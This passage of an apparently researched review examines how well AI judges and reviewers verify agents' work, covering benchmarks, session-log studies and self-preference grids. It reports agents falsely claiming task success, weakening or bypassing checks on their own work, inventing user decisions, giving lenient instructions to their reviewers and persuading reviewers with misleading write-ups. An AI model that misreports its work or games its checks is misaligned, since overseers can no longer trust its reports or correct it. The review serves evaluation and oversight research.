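An executor's account can also mislead by leaving something out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 400 moral scenarios, each an image with a short text. They altered sound chains of reasoning by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail, then asked models and 800 human participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

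Omitted steps were the hardest errors for both people and models to find. People flagged 39% of the chains with an omission and 69% of those with a contradiction, compared with 16% of the sound chains. When asked a generic question, models detected 31% of the omissions. Listing the error types in the prompt raised this to 79%, while the share of sound chains wrongly flagged stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90% but also led models to flag half of the sound chains.

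The list of error types helped the judge distinguish sound work from flawed work, which the warning in *Gaming the Judge* apparently did not. If a judge approves whatever it doesn't flag, then with the generic question it approves 80% of sound chains and 69% of those with omissions, a ratio (t/f) of about 1.2. With the list, the ratio is about 3.8. A judge may therefore gain more from knowing which faults to look for than from a general instruction to be suspicious. However, the researchers planted these errors, and a list covers only the faults its writer expected.

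Repeating the generic check would have helped much less than its average detection rate suggests. Park, Deng and colleagues had a model check each of 50 chains containing an omission five separate times. A single check caught 28% of the omissions on average. If the checks had been independent, about 19% of the omissions would have escaped all five, but 58% did. The model caught the contradictions every time. This experiment is close to the measurement Han recommends, although the errors were planted and did not come from an executor in a pipeline.

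Tone also affected the human readers here. They reported an error in 47% of cases with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, although their stated trust in the model didn't change. Human judges in the earlier test ignored hedged phrasing, possibly because they were deciding whether an answer was correct, which is easier than deciding whether a moral argument has a gap.

### AI reviewers of scientific papers

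An AI reviewer of a scientific paper usually can't rerun the experiments, so it relies heavily on the authors' account of them. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) state in their survey, *Autonomous Research Agents*, that AI reviewers inflate the scores of AI-written papers, penalise critical or risk-disclosing statements, and reward confident overclaiming. The underlying studies support some of these claims better than others.

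The main source, *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared papers about the failures and risks of AI models with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same scores from human reviewers. Three AI reviewers scored the papers about failures and risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is a penalty for a paper's subject, and it doesn't establish that authors lose marks for disclosing the risks of their own work.

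Li, Gu and colleagues have more direct evidence from AI-written papers. The same AI reviewers scored these papers 0.14 to 0.33 points above human-written ones on matched topics, even though the system that wrote them had predicted the experimental results instead of running the experiments. The researchers then showed human annotators the 15 pairs in which AI reviewers had most favoured the AI-written paper. The annotators preferred the human-written paper in 57% of judgments and the AI-written one in 33%. Choosing the most extreme pairs makes some disagreement likely, so these percentages don't describe AI reviewing in general.

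The survey also cites *REMOR* (2025) for the claims about disclosure and overclaiming, but that paper is mainly about training a model to write more thorough reviews. Evidence that AI reviewers praise too much is stronger. In *Gen-Review* (2025), an AI reviewer with neutral instructions gave all but 35 papers a score above the acceptance threshold of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its most common score was 8 out of 10, a clear acceptance. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) examined ICLR papers that people had rated 3.5 on average. The AI scored 98% of them higher, by about 2.5 points on average. Reviewers this lenient let weak papers through regardless of how they are written.

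*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest equivalent to the experiment on web agents. Two models rewrote 120 ICLR submissions to sound more assertive or more cautious, among other changes, and five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored each version. More assertive claims of novelty raised the score by 0.19 points on average, and more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. Narrowing the stated scope also lowered scores more than broadening it raised them. Scores rose by 0.29 when the rewrite emphasised the paper's advantage in reported comparisons and fell by 0.30 when it played that advantage down. The chance of scoring 6 or higher differed by 13 percentage points between the two versions of the same evidence.

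So cautious wording does lower a paper's scores, even with judges from 2026. This does not show that AI reviewers reward overclaiming, because the assertive versions were supposed to stay within what the evidence supported. The experiment also controlled content less tightly than the web experiment did. Software checked that citations, equations and code survived, but only the instructions to the rewriting models protected the meaning of the text. The gains also varied with the rewriting model. Applying all six favourable changes at once raised scores by 0.38 points when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and by 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did.

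Li, Wang and colleagues also tried a strict prompt that told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered scores by 1.36 points on average, but the gap between the two ways of presenting evidence widened from 0.46 to 0.72 points. Across all the changes in wording, the prompt had no consistent effect on sensitivity. Like the warnings to the web judges, it made reviewers stricter without making them much better at discrimination.

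The effect of disclosing weaknesses is less clear. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) found that AI reviews matched the limitations stated by authors 4.5 times as closely as human reviews did, so authors who list weaknesses may be supplying the reviewer's criticisms. But that finding is about the content of reviews, and a reviewer can repeat a limitation without lowering the score.

Reviewers that respond to presentation can reasonably be defended, since a clearer paper is a better paper. Li, Gu and colleagues found some support for this when they had a model revise papers in response to AI reviews. Human annotators judged that the revisions had resolved 81 of 174 criticisms that changes to the text could address. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues, however, that automated rewriting without new experiments serves the AI reviewer's preferences and adds no substance.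 Both can be true of the same revision, so a change in a paper's score is harder to interpret than a changed verdict on a booking for the wrong date.

### How often executors write this way

Rewriting experiments measure how misleading narration affects a judge, but not how often executors produce it unprompted, because a model instructed to mislead wrote the text. If one failed run in ten included invented progress as persuasive as the rewritten narration, GPT-4o's false acceptance rate would rise by about 3 points instead of 27. Recorded runs in which agents falsely reported success are better evidence of how often this happens.

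Park, Deng and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning chains from six models on their moral scenarios. They found omissions in 56% to 68% of the chains, though some of these may be harmless abbreviation. Roughly 35% to 50% of the models' answers contained phrases of certainty and 24% to 48% contained phrases of doubt, but some prompts had asked the models to state how certain they were.

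## Recorded agent runs where success was claimed but not achieved

Some benchmarks record the state of a simulated world after an agent stops working, so researchers can compare what the agent claimed with what it changed. A run is a false success if the agent says the task is done but the recorded state shows that it is not. Nobody instructed the agents in these studies to mislead.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for false successes in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A language model plays a customer with a request, such as a flight change or a refund. The agent talks to the customer and calls the company's tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final state with the one the task required. The runs came from the benchmark's public leaderboard and covered eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and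 GPT-5.2.

The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of those, the agent claimed in its closing message that it had completed the task. In 753, it admitted failure, handed the customer to a person or stopped to ask for confirmation. The other 361 were unclear. False successes made up 36% of failures and 6% of all runs, but the share differed greatly between the three kinds of company.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes (share of failures) | Admitted failures | Unclear |
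|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These counts give a rough idea of how a verifier would perform if it accepted every claim of success. If every successful run also ended with such a claim, the verifier would approve 8,146 correct runs and 616 wrong ones, for a precision of 93%, compared with a success rate of 82% across all runs. Its false acceptance rate would be 36%. A judge is worth adding only if it improves on these results. There is more room for improvement in retail, where accepting every claim gives a precision of about 88%.

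The share of failures that agents presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani found that the Qwen model tended to reason that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had. This finding comes from reading one model's reasoning, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

### Claims written to a database

Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated personal apps, such as those for payments, shopping and music. At the end of a run, the agent can write "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret a message to determine what the agent claimed. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because their agents wrote "success" every time they finished. In the other two, agents recorded a status in 1,879 failed runs and wrote "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

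For a verifier that receives a claim of success, the relevant figure is the share of such claims that are false. The agents in these two designs wrote "success" in 2,014 runs, and 71% of those claims were false. On tau2-bench the share is about 7%, under the same assumption as before. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in the agents' ability. The AppWorld runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and an agent that usually fails can rarely claim success truthfully.

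False claims of success were most common on the easiest AppWorld tasks, where they made up 88% of failed runs with a reported status, compared with 70% on the hardest. Agents that falsely claimed success on the easiest tasks seem to have stopped early, since they made 23 calls on average, while those that admitted failure made 37.

### What the labels count

On tau2-bench, a pattern-matching program assigned the labels by searching each closing message for phrases of completion, such as "has been processed", and failure, such as "I cannot". A person who checked 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

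But the program did not check what the claim was about. If an agent reports that a refund has gone through, the run counts as a false success whether the agent refunded the wrong order or refunded nothing. A judge could catch the missing refund by comparing the agent's report with its tool calls, but to catch the wrong refund it would also have to work out which order the customer meant.

Advani's most encouraging figure is the 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also act, for example by changing a phone setting, and can find out whether the fix worked. Advani hypothesizes that this independent check may suppress false claims. But telecom is the only domain that works this way, and it supplied just 15 false successes. Its troubleshooting tasks also differ from refunds and bookings, which the labelling program's phrases suit better. Only 18% of telecom failures were unclear, though,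 which limits how much the poorer fit of those phrases could explain. Nobody has yet run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

### Five judges on the same runs

Advani then gave 295 tau2-bench runs to five judges. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and stated its confidence, which Advani converted into a suspicion score. In the basic version, the judge read the whole run. In other versions, Advani removed the closing message, removed everything the agent had said, added a checklist of five criteria, or told the judge to go through the run turn by turn.

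The measure was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike the false acceptance rate, AUROC doesn't depend on the suspicion score at which a judge rejects a run.

| Judge | Whole run | Closing message removed | All the agent's messages removed | Whole run and task specification |
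|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

No judge scored above 0.65 under any prompt, including the checklist and the turn-by-turn instruction. With about a hundred runs of each kind, chance alone can move a score by roughly 0.08 in either direction. So most of these scores can't be distinguished from guessing, and most differences between prompts are too small to interpret.

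The last column is the most surprising, because the specification listed the actions that the task required, which should reduce much of the judge's work to comparing two lists. Advani concludes that judges have the information and fail to use it. This may be right, but only three of the five judges received the specification, and all three are models from 2024 and 2025. For the classifiers described below, Advani also cut each tool result to 300 characters and each tool call's arguments to 200. If the judges read the same shortened records, they could have missed the detail that made a run wrong.

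### How much the confident closing explains

Advani attributes the judges' poor results to confident closing messages. Three judges scored runs with assertive closings 0.27 to 0.36 lower on suspicion than runs where the agent admitted failure at the end. In pairs of one false success and one admitted failure, the judges were more suspicious of the admitted failure 70% to 82% of the time. Advani calls this systematically wrong, but both kinds of run had failed, and a sensible judge would be more certain about the admitted failures because an admission is good evidence of failure.

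A small rewriting test is better evidence. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of failed runs to claim success and left the tool calls unchanged. On the 45 runs whose original messages explicitly admitted failure, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11. So the closing message affects judges, as the experiments with rewritten reasoning suggested.

The closing message can't be the main obstacle, though, because even without it the best judge reached only 0.64. Removing all of the agent's messages didn't help either. A more likely obstacle is that a failed run on tau2-bench often contains plausible actions with plausible results, and the judge has to notice that one of them is wrong or missing.

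The AppWorld test of judges is much weaker evidence than the AppWorld count of false claims. Three judges saw an ordered list of the names of the agent's calls, and in two of the three versions they also saw the task, but they never saw the data the apps returned. The best AUROC was 0.54, and Advani concludes that judges took long sequences of calls as a sign of completion. But all 200 runs in this test had failed, so the AUROC measures only whether judges were more suspicious of the failures that the agent had claimed as successes than of the other failures. A list of call names gives judges little reason to make that distinction, even when they know the task.

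### Why word counts did better

Advani also trained simple classifiers on the runs. They count words and pairs of adjacent words, give more weight to those that appear in few runs, and learn from labelled examples which ones are associated with false success. On tau2-bench tasks absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. A fine-tuned neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. A simple classifier takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds.

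The word-counting classifiers beat the judges, but they had learned from thousands of graded runs at the same simulated companies, while the judges had seen no graded examples. A classifier can learn that agents often mishandle a certain kind of request without being able to identify what went wrong in a particular run. When Advani trained the classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above the best judge. Adding about a hundred labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83.

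The results could also be circular, because the closing messages supplied both the labels and the classifiers' evidence. By definition, every false success contains a phrase claiming completion, but a genuine success need not, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising successes that lack such phrases. When Advani tested for this, removing the 30 most important words and phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and training on everything except the closing message gave an AUROC of 0.924, against 0.934 for the closing message alone. These results are reassuring, but they come from the easier kind of test, in which runs of the same task can appear in both the training and the test data, so a classifier may have recognised tasks that agents usually fail.

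Advani's remaining control is AppWorld, where a classifier scored 0.95 using only the names of the calls. This removes the overlap in wording, but the test groups add up to exactly the 1,879 failed runs. The classifier was therefore separating failures the agent had claimed as successes from failures it had admitted, a distinction the status in the database already provides. It did not have to distinguish false claims of success from true ones, as a verifier must, so only the other headline score, 0.83, is relevant to verification.

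Advani reports that the tau2-bench classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. When each flagged a tenth of the runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%. But the published figures imply that false successes made up only about 7% of the runs used to test the classifier, compared with about 46% of those used to test the judge. Even a perfect judge could catch only about 22% of the false successes in the judge's test set by flagging a tenth of the runs. If the judge's error rates stayed the same on the classifier's test set, it would catch about 15% of the false successes there, and the classifier would still catch nearly five times as many.

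At that setting, half of the classifier's flags are false alarms. Advani recommends using it only to choose which runs a person should look at, and checking the recorded state directly when the stakes are high.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Companies often judge a support agent by whether customers seem happy. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested this measure on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench. Three people read 150 conversations without seeing the tool calls and rated, on a seven-point scale, how it would feel to be the customer. They rated 40 conversations at 5 or higher, and the agent had failed the task in 23 of those (57.5%).

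This figure needs to be compared with the agents' failure rate across the whole sample, which was 57.3%. If a satisfied rating counts as approval, the panel approved 17 of the 64 successful conversations and 23 of the 86 failed ones. That is 27% in both cases, so a satisfied rating gave no information about success. The clearest case is an agent that the researchers cut off after six steps. It completed none of its tasks but got the panel's second-highest rating among the twelve configurations in that experiment.

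The panel's result is weaker evidence against human judgment than it appears. The instructions asked the raters how it felt to be served and told them that an agent could feel great to deal with without solving the problem. Without the tool calls, the raters could hardly have known whether the agent had solved it, much like a judge that sees only the request and the reply.

A judge that read the tool calls and the customer's goal did better. In about 3,700 conversations by 25 agent configurations from six companies, the agents failed 40.2% of the time, but only 20.0% of the time when this judge rated the conversation 5 or higher. The counts imply that it approved 53% of the successes and 20% of the failures, which gives a t/f of 2.7 and a verifier gain of 20 points. A second judge, which saw only the conversation and rated it as an ordinary shopper might, did about as well as chance, with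 an AUROC of 0.49 compared with 0.73 for the first judge.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than how capable the judge is. Their comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the two judges also had different instructions. One was told to prioritize policy and task resolution, and the other to go by how the chat felt. The 0.73 also doesn't mean that these judges were better than Advani's at catching false successes, because it covers all failures, including those the agent admitted, which are much easier to spot.

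The judge's error rates also varied with the runs it read. Claude Opus 4.8, the study's main judge, approved 30 of the 86 failures (35%) in the panel's 150 conversations, compared with 20% of failures in the larger set. The 150 conversations came from a single model in various configurations, some deliberately weakened, serving simulated customers with more difficult personalities. The covariance identity allows for this kind of dependence on the executor, although here the customers changed as well.

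Individual cases suggest when a judge can detect a failure despite a satisfied customer. In a retail conversation, the customer wanted all pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple v-neck in size S. The agent got 12 of 13 tool calls right but left one order unchanged and reported that it had completed both modifications. The judge could read the tool calls but still gave the conversation 7 out of 7. In an airline conversation, the agent booked the wrong itinerary and the customer thanked it warmly. The judge that rated satisfaction gave 7, but GPT-5.4 gave 1.

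The paper presents GPT-5.4 as a judge from a different provider. But GPT-5.4 had also read the tool calls, and the rater that accepted the result had not, so the case is no evidence that changing the provider helps.

The remaining case comes from a separate set of mathematics tutoring sessions. In the problem, eleven players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but then gave the total as 165 instead of 330. The student rated the session 10 out of 10, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 1 out of 7. All the evidence of this mistake was in the conversation, whereas the only sign of the unchanged T-shirt order was a missing call in a list of otherwise correct ones.

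Judges were far better at comparing agents than at checking single conversations. The main judge's average scores for each agent ranked the 25 configurations almost as the recorded outcomes did, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than ten points, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time. Scores also varied with the judge's developer. Claude Opus 4.8's score minus GPT-5.5's was 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents. Bodhwani and colleagues call this self-preference, but the difference could come from bias in either judge.

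### Coding sessions with real users

Simulated customers may be easier to satisfy than real ones, because real customers eventually check their bank statements. Some developers publish logs of their sessions with coding agents, which makes it possible to study real users.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 code repositories. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

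In about 3,600 of the episodes (22.6%), the agent misreported its own work. Typically it said that a feature worked or that tests had passed, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. In more than a quarter of these episodes, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, for instance by reporting that it had met a condition when the required file was missing.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, while inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of episodes. That share could have grown because other problems, such as faulty code, declined faster, so the trend doesn't show that agents misreported their work more often. The growth is statistically significant only when sessions in code editors and on the command line are pooled. Inaccurate self-reports made up 27% of episodes on the command line and 20% in editors, and command-line sessions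 became more common, so this shift could explain some or all of the growth.

Tang and colleagues also report that, among episodes whose resolution appears in the log, the developer had to push back in 91% and the agent corrected itself in only 3%. The method largely guarantees a result like this, because an episode enters the data only if a developer objected, so mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone objected would seldom appear.

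A count based on developers' complaints omits mistakes that they noticed and fixed without comment. More importantly for verifiers, it also omits false claims of success that developers believed. The count therefore mostly covers false claims that developers caught, which did the least harm.

To avoid this dependence on complaints, another research team had a judge, Claude Opus 5, read 8,600 coding sessions and compare what the agent told the user with the tool outputs in the log. Some of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset that Tang and colleagues also used, so the two studies are not fully independent. In 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, the judge found severe overselling, meaning a false or unsupported claim that was either blatant or had serious consequences. In 1.9%, the agent had severely weakened or bypassed a check on its own work, though almost half of these sessions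 came from one user.

Some agents misreported the verification itself. They told the user that review agents had approved the code when none had, or that a review had passed before it was complete. In one session, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned an empty answer 16 times. The agent invented a choice for each question and saved these choices in a file of user decisions that later agents were meant to treat as settled. A downstream verifier would have checked the work against these invented decisions and found that it matched.

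The 1.8% figure probably undercounts serious cases. The researchers told the judge to call a case severe only if the log contained strong evidence, and while refining the rubric they had a second model argue against every such finding. They also found lies of omission hard to detect, because spotting one means searching the whole session for something that isn't there. Park, Deng and colleagues had the same difficulty detecting missing steps in moral arguments. The count also leaves out any kind of case the judge tends to miss.

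### Why the counts differ

The 6% of tau2-bench runs and the 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions measure different things, so the lower second figure is not evidence that false success is rarer in real use.

| Evidence | Users | How a failure comes to light | Result | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench runs (Advani) | Simulated | A program compares the final state with the task | 616 false successes in 9,876 runs | False claims made during runs that succeeded |
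| Session logs (Tang and colleagues) | Real | The developer objects | About 3,600 inaccurate reports in 20,574 sessions | False claims that the developer believed |
| Session logs read by a judge | Real | The judge finds a contradiction or an unsupported claim | Severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions | Omissions, and anything the log doesn't record |

The benchmark counts every failed task with a claim of completion, however small the mistake. The judge's 1.8% counts only severe cases, but these could include sessions in which the agent did the main task correctly and lied about running the tests, which the benchmark would record as successes. A coding session is also much longer than a support conversation and contains many claims, any of which could be false.

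Benchmarks measure outcomes reliably, but they simulate the user with a language model following a script. Session logs involve real users but don't include the correct final state. To get both advantages, researchers would have to replay tasks from real sessions in an environment that records the result. This would also allow fair comparisons between models, which the session studies cannot offer because developers choose different models for different work.

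### Reviewers in a working pipeline

None of these studies follows a wrong result through a pipeline in which one agent works and another reviews. The most detailed description of this is a personal account, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Greenblatt had been running long projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In the largest set-ups, a planning agent gave tasks to worker agents, and other agents reviewed the results.

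Workers often stopped early and reported that they had finished. In one case, Greenblatt asked an agent to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets the program do other work while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but never made the program use them, and it described the result as an "additive approach". The existing tests still passed because the code they exercised hadn't changed, so a verifier that relied on them would have approved the work.

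Separate reviewers helped, and in simple cases they gave a reasonably accurate account of the work. In harder cases, the worker's write-up sometimes convinced them that the worker had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the kind of cheating that had occurred, though such instructions generally improved reviews. When a reviewer found unfinished work, the worker might reply that it was short of time, although there was no deadline, or that it had left the item for later. Reviewers often accepted these excuses.

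Workers that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a more lenient review. Greenblatt also required the worker to go through a checklist and output a statement that it had done so before it could stop. This kind of check verifies only that the worker output the statement, and sometimes the worker did so without having done the work.

Agents were much more forthcoming when someone asked them directly. Greenblatt had one agent merge several approaches to a problem, and it didn't point out that one of them got its good score by cheating. When asked, it said so immediately. Likewise, when an agent that had just reported finishing a task was asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it would usually admit that it hadn't. A verifier could easily add such questions to its routine, although an executor's answer is still only its own account of what it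 did.

Greenblatt estimates that prompts and reviews tailored to each problem resolved about 80% of one aspect of it and about 50% of another. These estimates are impressions, and Redwood Research publishes no counts to support them. Greenblatt also warns that the tasks were unusually hard, often difficult to check, and far from typical use, which probably made the behaviour more common. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks. The account is best taken as evidence that reviewers in real projects can be persuaded by misleading text that no researcher planted, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

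One reader reported that agents in AI Village, a public experiment in which groups of agents pursue shared goals, had "solved" a hacking challenge by marking its tasks as completed. A verifier that checked the status of those tasks would have been reading the executor's own claim, as would anyone who trusts the status field in AppWorld.

Another reader distinguished two problems that the account tends to conflate. An agent may put in little effort and present the result as better than it is, or it may try hard but be unable to do the task. The reader suspected that the second problem is more dangerous because it leads to answers that look right to people and to the AI itself. Greenblatt's direct question works only if the executor has the information to answer it. An executor that has misread the restocking clause will sincerely say that it followed every instruction.

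## Experiments that pair each verifier with different executors

A judge may approve a mistake by an executor from its own model family because the two share training, because the judge approves almost anything, or because the mistake would fool most judges. Observing one judge check one executor can't separate these explanations. The covariance identity can't either, because it holds regardless of why the verifier is lenient where the executor fails.

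### What a full grid can separate

Suppose three models handle the same refund requests. Each then judges all the wrong results, including its own, without knowing which model produced each one. The table gives invented false acceptance rates.

| Judge | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 40% |

Model A approves 80% of its own errors and an average of 55% of the other models' errors. This 25-point gap overstates A's own-error effect, because B and C also approve more of A's errors than of each other's, so A's errors must be unusually convincing. Model C's errors are the easiest to spot, so its approval rates of 40% for its own errors and 45% for the others' hide an own-error effect.

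To remove both distortions, we can add the rates at which two models approve their own errors and subtract the rates at which they approve each other's. For A and B, this gives 80 + 60 − 60 − 60 = 20 points. If A is lenient in general, it approves both its own errors and B's more often, and the increases cancel out. If A's errors convince everyone, both models approve them more often, and these increases cancel too. The result is the sum of the two own-error effects. We can't tell from one pair how that sum divides between the models, but the other two pairs also give 20 points, so each model's effect must be 10 points.

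An experiment fills in only the diagonal of this table if models check only their own work, and only one column if several judges check a single executor's work. Neither design provides all the cells needed for the subtraction.

### Judges that approve almost everything

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured leniency on a large scale in *Beyond Consensus*, a study led from the National University of Singapore. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs, and the same 14 models then judged all of it. Many different comments on a faulty program can be valid, so a program could not check the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and the labelling for five of those models took about 200 hours.

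Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only 453 of the 5,973 labelled items were invalid, so a judge could miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that approved everything, and its verifier gain would be only 1.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 83.8% of the valid feedback and caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback. It would be right only about 82% of the time, but its verifier gain would be 3.2 points.

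Some errors seem to get past almost every judge. When Jain and colleagues rejected feedback that at least four of the 14 judges had flagged, they caught only 30.9% of the invalid items, so more than two-thirds drew three flags or fewer. A majority vote caught 19.2%. It would have caught only about 4% if each judge had flagged a random quarter of the invalid items, so most judges must have flagged the same obvious errors.

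The labels cover six executors and 14 judges, but Jain and colleagues don't test whether judges treat their own errors differently. They assume that each judge treats every executor's work alike, and use this to estimate how often a new model's feedback is valid. Their estimates came within 1.2 percentage points of the experts' labels, but this barely tests the assumption because so little of the feedback was invalid. If one judge's approval rate for its own errors were 20 points higher, its approval rate for all its own feedback would rise by only about 1.5 points, and it would be just one of 14 judges.

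A judge's strictness can also change with the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared newer judges' mistakes with human explanations. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding agents' work and often treated optional conditions as requirements, but in research tasks it accepted partial reasoning and near-matches. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps in coding but was strict about facts and formatting in research. A leniency rate measured on one kind of work may therefore not predict the rate on another.

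### Self-checks, relatives and other families

Lu and colleagues, who defined verifier gain, measured it when models checked their own solutions, solutions from other models in their family, and solutions from other families. They tested 37 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks including Sudoku, school mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other families. Models that solved more problems approved more of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

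They also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using software that converts each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Across pairings of 12 models, false acceptance rose with similarity both within and between families, and the gain fell with similarity between families. Two models from different developers may therefore be a poor pair if they tend to write similar solutions.

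Reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers through longer reasoning, widened the gap between checking its own solutions and checking those of other model families. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems and rejected fewer of their own correct solutions, but they also approved more of their own errors. The gain from self-checking fell, while the gain from checking other families' solutions rose.

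A possible reason is that the trained models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appear in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's models' solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check can then catch only errors that the first missed, as in Han's chains of checks, so it may find few even if the model has no bias towards its own work.

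Part of the pattern would appear even if the executor and verifier were unrelated. A judge that approves 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones gives a gain of 27 points with an executor that is right 40% of the time, but only 15 points with one that is right 75% of the time. When a model checks its own solutions, training that improves it also makes it a better executor, which leaves less to gain. When it checks solutions from other families, the executors stay the same, so a better judge gains more.

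This arithmetic can't explain the rise in false acceptance, which can depend on which solutions are wrong but not on how many. Han cites evidence that stronger executors make errors that are harder to detect, and when a strong model checks itself, the executor is always strong too. The similarity result has the same weakness, because two strong models will often write similar solutions to problems they both solve. Lu and colleagues tested many pairings, but their averages and correlations don't adjust for how convincing each executor's errors are.

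The study also blurs the comparison by counting a base model and its post-trained version as different families, although the two share most of their training. Its DeepSeek family probably overlaps with the others in a similar way, since DeepSeek built its reasoning models of this size by retraining Llama and Qwen models. If shared training causes shared errors, counting these pairs as cross-family could make the average benefit of an unrelated judge look smaller than it is. The study includes no closed frontier model.

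Gains also varied with the kind of task, and were larger for logic puzzles and mathematics than for factual questions.

### An audit of every pairing

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a full grid called VeriMap. Six models that can read images answered questions about medical pictures, such as where a finding lies or how many there are. Each model first judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models approved 71.0% of their wrong answers. The published results imply that they approved about 84% of their correct ones, so the ratio t/f was below 1.2 and approval was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

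For the grid, each of the six models judged the wrong answers from all six, again in a fresh conversation and without being told which model wrote them. This gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers, and any approval was a mistake.

Jin and colleagues analysed the verdicts with a logistic regression, which works much like the subtraction in the refund example but uses odds (the chance of approval divided by the chance of rejection). One term measures how lenient each judge is in general, and another measures how convincing each executor's errors are. The regression also adjusts for differences between datasets and questions, including questions on which one particular judge approves almost any answer. A final term for each judge applies only when the judge and the executor are the same model, and it measures how much that match changes the odds of approval after adjusting for the other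 terms.

All six judges were more likely to approve a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, with the odds of approval rising by a factor of between 2.32 and 8.53. If a judge would approve 60% of another model's errors on a question, an increase in that range would mean it approved between 78% and 93% of its own.

Odds ratios can make the effect sound larger than it is. In a separate sample of 1,200 answers, half of them correct, the judges' approval rates were 6 to 36 percentage points higher for their own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers, with an average gap of about 18 points. The gap was 13 points for MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the grid.

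The judges also approved about 10 points more of their own *correct* answers, so much of the effect isn't specific to errors. The 7-point difference between the two averages is statistically significant, but no single model's difference is significant after correction for multiple tests. Measured in odds, four of the six models favoured their own wrong answers slightly less than their own correct ones.

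Most of this could happen because a judge works out the question again and approves any answer that matches its conclusion. Its own earlier answer usually matches, whether right or wrong, while another model's wrong answer matches only if both made the same mistake. In a further test, the models again solved 1,503 cases they had got wrong, without seeing their earlier answers. They gave the correct answer in 8% of cases, and in 76% they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it.

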